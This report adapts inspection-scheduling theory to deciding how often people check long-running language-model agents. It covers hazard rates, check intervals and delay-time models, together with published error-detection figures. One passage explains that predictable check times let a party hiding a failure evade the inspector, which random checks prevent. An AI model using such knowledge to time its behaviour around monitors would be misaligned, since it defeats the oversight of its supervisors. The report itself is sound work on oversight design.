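# Inspection scheduling for deteriorating systems and rising error rates late in agent runs

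## Check intervals, failure rates and long agent runs

Inspection scheduling is the part of maintenance theory that deals with systems whose failures stay hidden until someone checks. A failed light bulb is obvious, but a failed safety valve looks like a working one until somebody tests it. Munford (1976) draws this contrast in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* and describes the resulting trade-off. Each inspection costs money or takes the system out of service, but if inspections are rare, a failed system may stay in use for a long time. The early models date from the 1950s and 1960s and suited equipment such as fire-fighting apparatus and early-warning systems.

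Language-model agents raise the same problem. In these programs, a large language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the results. People now leave agents to work for dozens or hundreds of steps at a time. An early mistake can go unnoticed while later steps build on it, so the supervisor has to decide how often to stop the agent and check its work.

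### Steps, checks and hidden errors

A run is the sequence of steps that an agent takes on one task. At each step the model produces some reasoning and a proposed action, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records runs as a series of thoughts, actions and observations. Its runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix real software issues, and 33 on TerminalBench, where they solve tasks at a command line, and the longest reached 200.

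In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which one error stayed hidden for most of the work. An agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder under version control. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The error first showed at step 23, when the command to stage the finished files failed with a message that the folder was not a repository.

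Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own, but signs of an error often appear earlier. Of the 47 coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 40 contained an explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 68 of 95 failed multi-agent runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. (A language model annotated the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample.) An error can therefore leave clear traces in the log and still count as hidden for scheduling, because nothing is done about it until someone looks for it.

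A check is an inspection of the work so far that can reveal a hidden error, done by a test suite, a second model that reads the log, or a person. The check interval is the number of steps, or the time, between two successive checks, and the steps in between form a segment. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one yes-or-no check by a model at 0.874 of an ordinary model call, so checking after every step nearly doubles the cost of a run. A single check at the end adds almost nothing to the cost, but in the website example it would have come after the agent had written the whole site in the wrong place. Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, defines the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failure.

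### Hazard rate, survival curve and Weibull shape

How often to check depends on how often errors arise and when they arise. The standard measure is the hazard rate, which is the rate of failure at a given moment among systems that have survived until then. If most runs have already gone wrong by step 80, few are left to go wrong at step 81, so a simple count of new failures would make step 81 look safe even if the remaining runs were likely to fail there.

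For an agent that acts in discrete steps, the hazard rate becomes a step error rate, the chance that the next step goes wrong given that none has so far. The same definition works for any event that ends the period being measured. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, the event is the agent's decision to make a claim, which ends the episode.

The survival curve S gives the share of runs still free of error at each point. In steps, it is a product of the chances of getting through each one:

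S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

In continuous time, with hazard h(t), the probability of no failure by time t is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u)du). Small failure rates add up over many steps. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. If these rates held at every step, about 43% of 28-step software runs and 17% of 33-step computer-use runs would contain no wrong step (this is a calculation from their rates, not one of their findings).

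Rates need not hold steady, and the usual way to describe a changing one is the Weibull distribution, a family of lifetime curves with two parameters:

S(t) = exp[−(t/a)ᵏ], h(t) = (k/a)(t/a)ᵏ⁻¹

In the Weibull distribution, the scale a stretches or compresses the time axis. The shape k determines whether the hazard rises (k > 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k < 1) over time. Munford cites one type of electron tube with a shape of 1.7, which means that old tubes failed at a higher rate than new ones. When k = 1, the Weibull distribution becomes the exponential distribution, the only distribution with a constant hazard.

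The table below shows three shapes with the scale set at 100 steps. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic and describe no actual agent.

| Weibull shape | Hazard per step at step 10 | at step 50 | at step 100 | Runs free of error at step 10 | at step 50 | at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 (rising) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 99% | 78% | 37% |
| k = 1 (constant) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
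| k = 0.5 (falling) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 73% | 49% | 37% |

Under all three hazards, 37% of runs are still intact at step 100, so the success rate at the end of the task doesn't distinguish them. Someone scheduling checks would still want to treat them differently, because 41 in 100 runs go wrong in the second half under the rising hazard, compared with only 12 or 13 under the falling hazard.

In the constant row, the hazard never changes, but 39 runs in 100 have their first error in the first half and 24 in the second, because fewer intact runs remain. A cluster of first errors early in the run therefore does not prove that the hazard falls.

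### The constant-rate baseline

The simplest schedule assumes a constant hazard h. Each check costs c₁, and an error costs c₂ for every unit of time it stays hidden. Barlow and Hunter proposed this model of costs in 1960, and Munford uses it as the first of his two cost models.

Suppose that checks come every x units of time. Checking then costs c₁/x per unit of time. Errors arise at rate h, and as long as hx is small, an error is about equally likely to arise anywhere in a segment. On average it waits half a segment for the next check and costs c₂x/2. Together:

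C(x) = c₁/x + hc₂x/2

*Standard model for maintenance interval optimization*, a course page on maintenance engineering, uses the same general form, in which the cost of each maintenance activity is divided by the interval and the failure rate multiplies the cost of a failure. The first term of C(x) shrinks as the interval grows and the second gets bigger. Setting the derivative, −c₁/x² + hc₂/2, to zero gives the best interval:

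x = √(2c₁/(c₂h))

At this point, checks and undetected errors cost the owner the same amount, and their total cost is √(2c₁c₂h) per unit of time.

Suppose a check takes as much work as four steps (c₁ = 4) and an error wastes every step built on it (c₂ = 1). These figures are also invented for illustration. The best interval is √800, or about 28 steps, with a hazard of 0.01 per step, and √200, or about 14 steps, with a hazard of 0.04. Quadrupling the hazard only halves the interval, and it doubles the work spent on checks and lost to errors, from 0.28 to 0.57 steps per step of the run.

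The square root also means that the cost curve is flat near its lowest point, so a moderately wrong interval does little harm. If the hazard doubles, keeping the old 28-step interval costs about 6% more than the best schedule. If the hazard rises to 0.04, the old interval costs 0.71 per step, which is 25% more than the best schedule's 0.57.

The square-root rule is an approximation that assumes hx is small. Munford gives the exact condition for a cycle that ends when a check finds the failure: e^(hx) − hx − 1 = c₁h/c₂. For the two cases above, this gives intervals of 27.0 and 12.9 steps, slightly shorter than those from the square-root rule.

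What one counts as the loss matters more. Munford's second model fits a production line on which nobody can tell when the fault began, so the owner has to scrap or rework everything made since the last good inspection. The loss then covers the whole segment instead of half of it, on average, and for small hx the best interval drops to √(c₁/(c₂h)), or 20 and 10 steps in the example. Agent runs are often similar, because if the supervisor cannot find the wrong step, it is safest to redo the whole segment. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* derives the same square root for this policy in its theory of agent costs.

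### Why a constant hazard gives equal spacing

The derivation assumed equal intervals, which is justified when the hazard is constant. Munford explains that a system with exponential lifetimes does not age, so its chance of surviving another t units is the same whether it is new or has already run for a long time. Suppose the best time for the first check is x steps after the start. If that check finds no error, the supervisor faces the same costs, hazard and open-ended future as at the start, so the best time for the next check is again x steps later, and likewise for each check after that.

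Evenly spaced checks are also best for a run with a fixed end, though the argument is slightly different. If two neighbouring segments have x steps each, moving the check between them by d steps makes one x + d steps long and the other x − d. The expected loss in a segment grows with the square of its length, so lengthening one segment adds more loss than shortening the other removes. The difference is hc₂d². In the example with a hazard of 0.01, moving a check by ten steps adds 1 to a cost of about 16 for the two segments. The move could be justified only if the hazard differed between the segments.

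Equal spacing is also the most common policy, according to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*. Developers have adopted it for agents too. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a large-model check every 3, 5 or 7 steps as the baseline for its own method, which triggers checks in response to events and costs less per task.

Two of Munford's assumptions fit agents badly. One is that an inspection always reveals the true state of the system. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a failed run, and the best managed it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but each model either raised too many false alarms or missed too many real failures. A missed error stays hidden for at least another segment. If each check caught an error with probability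 one half, independently of the last, the average error would stay hidden for one and a half segments, and the best interval in the example with a hazard of 0.01 would shrink from 28 steps to 16. Even this calculation may be optimistic, since a check that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

Munford also assumes that a failed system stays failed until someone repairs it, but agents sometimes repair their own work. In data from Zhao, Li and colleagues, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The h in the formula should therefore include only errors that would persist without a check. A supervisor who counts every wrong step will check too often.

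Neither problem alters the case for equal spacing, so long as the checks stay equally good and the hazard stays constant. In a long run, however, the hazard may not stay constant. Late steps might go worse because the text the model has to take into account grows with every step and the agent's own mistakes remain in it. Published curves of success against task length suggest, if anything, that the hazard falls. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard explained such data well, and later analyses put the Weibull shape for the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, which would mean a falling hazard. The paper also argues that a comparison across tasks cannot separate what happens within a task from differences between tasks. Does an agent become more likely to fail late in its run, as a worn machine does, and if so, how much should the schedule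 change?

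## Spacing checks when the failure rate rises

If the hazard rises during a run, evenly spaced checks are too frequent at the start, when failures are less likely, and too infrequent later. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best schedule for this case in 1963. They kept the two costs of the constant-rate model, c₁ and c₂, but allowed almost any failure distribution and set the time of each check separately.

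*Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook that treats their model as the standard inspection policy, states the other assumptions. The system has to work for an unlimited time, checks take no time, the first check after a failure always finds it, and checks don't change the hazard. Age matters because a check doesn't reset the hazard. An agent that passes a check at step 80 faces the hazard of step 81 rather than that of step 1.

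### The cost until detection

Let the checks come at times T₁, T₂ and so on, with T₀ = 0 as the start. F(t) is the chance that the system has failed by time t, and f(t) is the density of failures at that moment. If the failure falls between Tᵢ₋₁ and Tᵢ, the owner pays for i checks and for a wait of Tᵢ − t. Averaging over all possible failure times gives the expected cost until detection:

C = Σᵢ ∫ [c₁i + c₂(Tᵢ − t)] f(t)dt, where the i-th integral runs from Tᵢ₋₁ to Tᵢ

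To find the best positions, suppose that check i moves later by a small amount d. Failures between Tᵢ₋₁ and Tᵢ then wait d longer, which adds c₂d[F(Tᵢ) − F(Tᵢ₋₁)] to the expected cost. On the other hand, any failure in the short stretch just after Tᵢ now comes to light at check i instead of check i + 1. Such a failure has probability f(Tᵢ)d, and finding it earlier saves one check and a wait of Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ. In the best schedule the extra cost and the saving cancel for every check, which gives the recursion of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan:

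Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ = [F(Tᵢ) − F(Tᵢ₋₁)]/f(Tᵢ) − c₁/c₂

The fraction compares the failures that accumulated during the last segment with the density of new failures at its end. When that density is high relative to the accumulated failures, the next check must come soon. With a constant hazard and equal gaps, the recursion reduces to the exact condition for the constant-rate interval.

### Finding the first check

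Each position follows from the two before it, so the whole schedule depends on T₁. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan find T₁ by trial and error, in a procedure that Munford sets out:

1. Guess T₁ so that the expected loss from an undetected failure before the first check equals the cost of that check. In symbols, c₂∫F(t)dt = c₁, with the integral running from 0 to T₁.
2. Compute T₂, T₃ and the later checks from the recursion.
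3. If a gap comes out longer than the one before it, reduce T₁ and start again. If a gap comes out negative, increase T₁ and start again.

This example uses the rising hazard from the earlier table, with Weibull shape 2 and a scale of 100 steps, and again assumes that a check costs as much as four steps (c₁ = 4, c₂ = 1). The schedules and their costs are illustrative arithmetic. The first guess puts the first check at step 50.6. The recursion then places the next checks at about 75, 96, 114 and 129, but the gaps shrink so fast that the twelfth check would have to come before the eleventh. Moving the first check to step 52 is too large a correction, because the gaps then start to grow, from 17.8 steps for the sixth to 18.0 for the seventh. Further corrections give a first check at 51.3, which puts the checks near steps 51, 77, 98, 116 and 133.

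Any error in T₁ grows from one check to the next. Even starting at 51.0 instead of 51.3 eventually produces a negative gap between checks. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* calls the procedure difficult to compute for this reason, since each change to T₁ means recalculating the whole sequence. The error mostly affects late checks, though. With the guess of 50.6, the gaps turn negative only after about step 180, and fewer than 4% of runs get that far without an error.

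### When the gaps must shrink

The third step of the procedure relies on a theorem that the gaps of the best schedule never grow. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved it for densities that are Pólya frequency functions of order 2, or PF₂. A density is PF₂ if the ratio

f(t)/[F(t + u) − F(t)]

rises with t for every window length u above zero. The ratio compares the density of failures now with the chance of a failure within the next u steps. If the window becomes infinitely long, the denominator becomes 1 − F(t) and the ratio becomes the hazard. Every PF₂ density therefore has a rising hazard. The reverse doesn't follow, because a rising hazard meets the condition only for the infinite window.

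Equivalently, the logarithm of f must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. That slope is h′/h − h, where h′ is the rate at which the hazard changes. For a Weibull distribution with k above 1, h′/h equals (k − 1)/t, which falls with time, while h rises. The slope therefore always falls, so the theorem applies.

A sudden rise in the hazard can violate the condition. Suppose the hazard is 1% per step up to step 50 and 4% afterwards, and take a window of ten steps. At step 30 the ratio is 0.105. Just before step 50, the window contains only steps with the 4% hazard, and the ratio falls to 0.030. The density therefore isn't PF₂, even though the hazard never falls. Checks well after step 50 should still be closer together than those well before it, but near the jump the theorem no longer guarantees that each gap is shorter than the last.

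In 1976, Munford knew of no theory for computing the best schedule outside the PF₂ family. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* later gave an exact solution for any failure distribution. The solution uses dynamic programming, which works out each decision from the value of the situations that may follow it. It also covers checks that take time and sometimes miss a failure, which the 1963 model leaves out.

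### Keller's density of checks

Keller gave a much simpler approximation in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974). He assumes that checks are frequent enough to be described by a smooth curve n(t), the number of checks per unit of time. The gap between checks near time t is then about 1/n(t), and a failure at t goes undetected for about half that time. The number of checks made by time t is ∫₀ᵗ n(u)du.

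Keller minimised the resulting cost with the calculus of variations, but a rearrangement leads to the same answer. The owner pays for a check at time t only if no earlier check has found a failure, and with frequent checks the chance of this is close to S(t), the share of systems that still work. New failures arise at rate h(t)S(t). The expected cost is therefore

C = ∫ S(t)[c₁n(t) + c₂h(t)/(2n(t))]dt

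The bracket at each moment depends only on the n(t) of that moment, so it can be minimised separately for every t. Setting its derivative to zero gives

n(t) = √(c₂h(t)/(2c₁))

The local gap between checks, 1/n(t), is the constant-rate interval with the current hazard substituted for the constant one, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of the current hazard. In the shape-2 example, the hazard rises from 1% at step 50 to 2% at step 100, and the recommended gap falls from 28 steps to 20.

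To turn the density into positions, place check i where the integral of n(t) from the start reaches i. Keller himself proposed to put the first check at 1/n(0) and to step forward from there. Munford points out that this fails if the hazard starts at zero, because the first check would never come. With the integral, he obtains a closed formula for the Weibull distribution:

Tᵢ = [(k + 1)²c₁aᵏi²/(2kc₂)]^(1/(k + 1))

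The position of check i is therefore proportional to i raised to the power 2/(k + 1). When k = 1 the power is 1 and the checks are evenly spaced, but when k = 2 the power is 2/3, so each gap is shorter than the last. With the costs and scale of the example, Tᵢ is 44.8 times i^(2/3), which puts the checks near steps 45, 71, 93, 113 and 131, with gaps of 45, 26, 22, 20 and 18 steps.

The exact schedule places its first check at step 51. Keller's approximation assumes that failures happen, on average, halfway through a segment, but when the hazard starts at zero, most failures in the first segment happen towards its end. These failures go undetected for less than half a segment, so the first check can come later than Keller's approximation puts it. The hazard changes proportionally less within later segments, and the two schedules nearly coincide by the fifth check.

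### Equal risk in every segment

Munford and Shahani had proposed a rule in 1972 that needs neither trial and error nor frequent checks. They place the checks so that a system that is working at the start of a segment has the same chance p of failing before its end, whichever segment it is. The integral of the hazard over each segment is then the same number, θ = −ln(1 − p). For a Weibull distribution the positions are

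Tᵢ = a(iθ)^(1/k)

Under the equal-risk rule, finding the failure takes 1/p checks on average, and the whole schedule can be set by choosing the value of p that minimises the expected cost. *Optimal Inspection Schedule in an Imperfect EMQ Model* (Giri and Dohi, 2006) uses the rule to schedule inspections of a production process that can drift out of control, because solving for the number of inspections and all their times together was too hard. With equal risk, the only unknowns are the number of inspections and the time of the first.

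For the shape-2 example, the best p is about 29%. The table compares the resulting schedule with the others. Its totals are in steps of work and include all checks and all waiting until a check finds the first error. The first error arises after 89 steps on average.

| Schedule | First five checks | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best even spacing | 27, 53, 80, 107, 133 | 28.6 |
| Equal risk (Munford and Shahani) | 59, 83, 102, 118, 131 | 26.1 |
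| Check density (Keller) | 45, 71, 93, 113, 131 | 25.8 |
| Exact recursion (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan) | 51, 77, 98, 116, 133 | 25.7 |

Even spacing ignores the tenfold rise in the hazard between step 10 and step 100, but its overhead is only about 12% higher than the best schedule's, a difference of three steps of work. The other three schedules differ from each other by less than that, and Keller's formula gets within 1% of the minimum without a search.

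The penalty for even spacing depends on how steeply the failure rate rises. Munford computed costs for a range of Weibull shapes. In the case closest to the example, where a check costs as much as five steps on a scale of 100, even spacing costs 4% more than the best schedule at shape 1.5 and 42% more at shape 4. The equal-risk rule stays within 3% of the minimum cost at every shape he tried.

However, the equal-risk rule changes the spacing too much when the hazard changes. It makes the density of checks proportional to the hazard, whereas Keller's density is proportional to the hazard's square root. In the example, the rule places the first check too late and the later ones too close together. This matters more when checks cost less. As the cost of a check approaches zero, the rule's cost approaches a limit about 9% above the minimum at shape 2, according to Munford's formula. Even spacing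 has the same limit.

The equal-risk rule also does less well under Munford's second cost model, in which the owner loses the whole segment when a failure occurs. With the same costs and shape 2, equal risk is 6% more expensive than the best schedule, and even spacing is 7% more expensive. A third rule, which bases each gap on the system's expected remaining life, comes within 0.2% of the best schedule's cost, but Munford found it harder to compute.

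### If the failure curve is uncertain

All of these schedules assume that the scale and shape of the failure curve are known. Munford tested how much errors in these values would raise the cost of the equal-risk rule. He set the scale, the shape and the cost ratio each 10% too high, 10% too low or correct, and computed the extra cost for all 27 combinations. The increase never exceeded 20% in the first cost model, but approached 30% in some cases in the second. Errors in the scale raised the cost most. Overestimating the shape was usually worse than underestimating it, so Munford advises choosing the lower value when in doubt. For a supervisor who only suspects that the hazard rises, this means staying closer to even spacing.

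A 10% error is small compared with not knowing the failure curve at all. Munford also reports Derman's 1961 rule for an owner who knows only that the system must fail by some time limit. The rule minimises the highest expected cost that any failure curve could produce. If checks are perfect, each gap between checks is shorter than the one before by c₁/c₂, which is four steps in the example. The gaps shrink because of the worst-case criterion, not because of anything known about the hazard. By the time of a late failure, the owner has already paid for many checks, so the failure must be found sooner to keep the total cost as low as for an early one. Keller's paper also gives a worst-case solution for an unknown failure probability.

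### A falling hazard

If the hazard falls during a run, the same reasoning implies that later checks should be further apart. This case matters for agents because some analyses of success against task length estimate a Weibull shape parameter below 1, which means a falling hazard. The theorem behind the trial-and-error procedure doesn't cover this case, because it requires a PF₂ density and a density with a falling hazard can't be PF₂. Keller's formula still applies, because its derivation doesn't assume a rising hazard.

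With shape 0.6 and the same scale and costs, Tᵢ is 21.5 times i^1.25. The checks fall near steps 21, 51, 85 and 121, and the gaps grow from 21 steps to 30, 34 and 37. The hazard drops from 1.5% per step at step 10 to 0.6% at step 100.

The best schedule must still satisfy the recursion of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, since its derivation only requires that moving a check would not improve the schedule. A solution with smoothly growing gaps has checks near steps 15, 40, 70 and 103, but the 1963 theorem does not prove that it is the best. Its first check comes earlier than Keller's because the hazard starts high, so failures are concentrated early in the first segment and go undetected for more than half of it.

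When checks are very cheap, even spacing again costs only slightly more than the best schedule, about 6% more at shape 0.6 compared with 9% at shape 2. A supervisor who is unsure whether the hazard rises or falls therefore loses little by spacing checks evenly, even though the best schedules for the two cases differ. Choosing a schedule for the wrong direction is worse, because checks then become less frequent as errors become more likely.

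### Checks that nobody can predict

The schedules so far are all fixed in advance, which is harmless if the failure comes from wear or an honest mistake. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, considers a person who may want to hide a failure. His example is a taxpayer who stops declaring some of his income, when an inspector can detect the offence only while it is going on. If the taxpayer knew the date of the next inspection, he would start paying again just before it, and the inspector would find nothing however well the dates matched the hazard. Viscolani therefore draws the inspection times from a Poisson process, in which the chance of an inspection in the next moment doesn't depend on when the last one took place, so past inspections don't help predict the next. The planner chooses only the average rate, which can rise over time as the hazard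 does. Random checks take longer to find a failure, because the gaps are uneven and a failure is more likely to fall into a long one. At a constant rate, the average wait is a full average gap instead of half of one. For a constant hazard h, the best rate is √(c₂h/c₁), about 1.4 times the rate for fixed checks. With a hazard of 1% per step and the costs of the example, the best schedule checks every 20 steps on average instead of every 28, and the total cost rises from 0.28 to 0.40 steps per step of the run.

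## The delay between an error and its damage

Many errors do no harm at first, although this report has so far treated hidden errors as harmful from the moment they arise. An agent that misreads the format of a data file does little harm until it writes code for the wrong format. A check before that point prevents damage that a later check can only limit.

The delay-time model describes failure in two stages. First, a defect arises that an inspection could find. Then, after a random period called the delay time, the defect causes a failure. Christer proposed the idea for building maintenance in 1976, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant. Wang points out in *Delay Time Modelling* that, unlike in the standard inspection policy, there is a warning period before the failure and the operators notice the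 failure as soon as it happens.

The length of the delay depends partly on who is looking. Wang gives the example of a car exhaust that falls off because its bracket has rusted through. The driver has almost no warning, but a mechanic under the car could have found the rust weeks or months earlier.

### Defects that cause damage before the next check

Suppose that defects arise at a constant rate r, and that a check every T steps finds all defects present. Take a defect with a delay of h steps (in this section h is a delay and not the hazard). If h is longer than T, a check always comes before the damage. If h is shorter, the damage comes first only when the defect arises in the first T − h steps of the segment. A defect is equally likely to arise anywhere in the segment, so the chance of this is (T − h)/T. Averaging over all delays, with density f(h), gives the share of defects that cause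 damage before the next check:

b(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ((T − h)/T) f(h)dh

Wang derives an equivalent formula for the number of failures per segment, r∫₀ᵀF(t)dt, where F(t) is the chance that a delay lasts at most t. Dividing this by rT, the number of defects per segment, gives b(T).

For an exponential delay with mean m, the integral is

b(T) = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With a mean delay of 10 steps, about 21% of defects cause damage if checks come every 5 steps, 37% if they come every 10 and 57% if they come every 20. Halving the interval from 10 steps to 5 therefore doubles the cost of checking but removes only 42% of the damage. (These figures and the table below are illustrative arithmetic.)

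### The best interval

Let c₁ again be the cost of a check, and let D be the extra cost of a failure compared with correcting the defect at a check. The cost per step is then

C(T) = c₁/T + rDb(T)

If T is well below the mean delay m, a defect waits about T/2 steps for a check, and at each of these steps it has a chance of about 1/m of causing damage. This makes b(T) about T/(2m), and the best interval about

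T = √(2mc₁/(rD))

This is the constant-rate formula with D/m as the loss for each step that an error stays hidden. Either halving the mean delay or doubling the defect rate divides the best interval by √2, or about 1.4.

The approximation fails when delays are short. For exponential delays, the exact condition is

1 − (1 + T/m)e^(−T/m) = c₁/(rDm)

The left side is always below 1, so the equation has no solution if c₁ is at least rDm, and checking at any interval then takes more work than it saves. The table assumes one defect per 100 steps, a check that takes as much work as 4 steps and a failure that adds 100 steps. Without checks, the damage would add 1.00 steps of work per step.

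| Mean delay (steps) | Interval from the square-root formula | Exact best interval | Defects that still cause damage | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 31 | 14% | 0.27 |
| 40 | 18 | 21 | 22% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 13 | 16 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 9 | 14 | 46% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 68% | 0.95 |
| 4 or less | 6 or less | no checks | 100% | 1.00 |

As the mean delay gets shorter, the best interval between checks also gets shorter, but only up to a point. In this example, the interval falls to a minimum of about 13 steps at a mean delay of 7 or 8 steps, then grows again as the delay shortens further. When most defects cause damage within a few steps, only very frequent checks would catch them in time, and the damage prevented would not justify checking that often.

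### Equal intervals and changing defect rates

*Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model* (Cerone, 1990) considers an item that must work at a known future time L, such as the start of a mission. The owner can check it n times, at T, 2T and so on, and wants to maximize the chance that it still works at L. Cerone shows that if the time to a defect and the delay are both exponentially distributed, the best interval is L/(n + 1), which makes the gap between the last check and L equal to the gap between checks. He attributes this to the memoryless property of the exponential distribution, which also justified equal spacing under a constant hazard. He compared only schedules with a regular interval, so his result doesn't prove that irregular schedules are worse.

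Cerone also computed cases with a rising defect rate. In one, a defect is equally likely to arise at any time between 0 and 10, so the longer the item has gone without one, the more likely one is to arise soon. The delay averages 2. With one check before a mission at time 8, the best time for the check is 4.9 instead of the midpoint, 4. The second gap is then shorter than the first, but the chance of success rises only from 50.7% to 51.2%. For a mission at time 12, the best time is 8.5 instead of 6, which raises the chance from 17.6% to 20.0%.

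Wang describes a hospital whose pumps also developed defects at a rising rate. The Weibull shape for the time to a defect was 1.42 for one type of pump and 2.41 for the other, and the fitted delays from defect to failure averaged about 57 and 108 days. The best regular inspection intervals were about 30 and 70 days, but the hospital checked its pumps only every six months. Wang warns that the result is sensitive to the cost of a failure, which the staff found very hard to estimate.

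In other models, a whole system produces many defects at a rate that changes over time. *A delay-time model for repairable machinery* (1997) uses a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which also assumes that defects arise independently. Its method estimates the best inspection interval from records of failures and of the number of defects found at each inspection.

If checks are frequent and conditions change slowly, Keller's argument for the density of checks also applies here. The gap between checks near time t is then about √(2m(t)c₁/(r(t)D)), where m(t) is the mean delay and r(t) is the defect rate. If the defect rate quadruples late in a run and delays stay the same, the gap should halve. If delays also quadruple, the gap should stay the same, so a rising error rate alone is not enough to justify denser checks late in a run.

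### Wrong assumptions and the actions built on them

In an agent run, the defect is typically a wrong assumption, and the damage is an action based on it. In the website example, the agent made the wrong assumption at step 2, and Zhao and colleagues judge that the run was beyond recovery from step 6 onward, when the agent had committed itself to the wrong folder.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* suggests that this order of events is common. The researchers restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs and measured how often it still succeeded. They call the step with the largest drop in success the decisive step, and it was usually where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. In 81% of cases the agent only read something at that step, and in 35 of 47 runs the step came no later than the agent's first edit. A check at that step would have found the code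 undamaged and could have found the error only by examining the agent's reasoning.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) defines a similar delay for computer-use tasks that span several applications. Its "static latent horizon" is the distance from a step that produces a wrong value to the first later step that uses it, measured on a graph of the dependencies between steps. It can be calculated before any agent attempts the task. The benchmark's designers chose in advance how many tasks would have short or long horizons, so the mix doesn't show how long errors stay latent in ordinary work.

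Agent failures depart from the delay-time model in two ways. First, the damage may go unnoticed when it happens. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents carried on past the point of no recovery in 82% of failed runs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) estimates that silent failures in a production agent system took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair. An agent's error can therefore be followed by a delay before the damage and then by a second period in which the damage is hidden and losses grow with time, as in the constant-rate model. A check in that second period is too late to prevent the damage, but it can still stop the losses from growing.

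The other difference is that many runs have no single defect. In 30 of the 47 restarted runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no one step accounted for half of the drop.

### Errors that agents correct unaided

Some defects never cause damage because the agent corrects them first. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked the wrong steps and judged whether the agent later recovered from each. Errors occurred in 83.68% of runs and 19.49% of steps. The agent recovered from 18.74% of the wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any.

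Step recovery was similar on the two benchmarks, at 19.18% on BFCL-v3 and 17.48% on τ²-bench. Complete recovery was much rarer on τ²-bench, at 3.37% compared with 17.95% on BFCL-v3, probably because τ²-bench runs contained more errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the recovery rates. Li and Cai's method, which trains the model on examples of recovery, raised step recovery by another 2.49 percentage points.

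In one of their examples, the agent corrected an error before it did any damage. A user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB, and the agent converted the amount to dollars but entered 20,000 as the limit. In its next action, it noticed the mistake and changed the limit to 2,857.14 dollars. If it hadn't, the damage would have come with the first payment above the intended limit.

Other studies find very different recovery rates. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite a first mistake. By that measure, 30.5% of runs recovered overall, with 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. They attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test exposes errors that the agent doesn't catch by reasoning alone. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026)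 reports no recovery in accuracy per step after the first error.

If agents correct a share q of defects before any damage, the defect rate in the formula becomes r(1 − q), and the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − q). Li and Cai's share of 18.74% would lengthen the interval by only 11%, and the 72% from software engineering would lengthen it by 89%. Both shares are upper limits on q, because Li and Cai's includes corrections at any later step and the software engineering figure includes agents that repaired the damage after a test had failed.

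### The length of the delay in steps

Three studies from 2026 measure how many steps pass between an error and its consequences, but they define the start and end differently.

| Source | Failed runs | Start | End | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 command-line runs | Decisive error | Agent no longer recovers | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Those with a visible sign | Decisive error | First visible sign of failure | About 10 |
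| *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* | 47 software runs | Largest drop in the chance of success | Chance of success below 15% | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 88 multi-agent runs | First fault that led to the failure | Final answer or end of the run | 5.5 |

The 10 steps in the second row are roughly the difference between the median step of the decisive error (7) and the median step of its first visible sign (16). Human annotators labeled these steps after reviewing draft labels from a language model. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

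The median of one step hides a wide spread. In 39.1% of the runs, the decisive error left no step for recovery. It left at least three steps in 43.9% of runs and more than ten in about 20%. From these shares one can estimate b(T) without assuming an exponential delay. If checks were perfect and errors equally likely anywhere in a segment, a check after every step would come too late for 39% of the decisive errors. Checks every three steps would come too late for about half of them, and checks every ten steps for between 54% and 71%. (The range reflects gaps in the published shares, and the calculation is not one of the study's findings.)

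Errors that leave no time for recovery cause the same damage under every schedule, so they shouldn't influence the interval. A supervisor can leave them out of r and compute m from the remaining errors.

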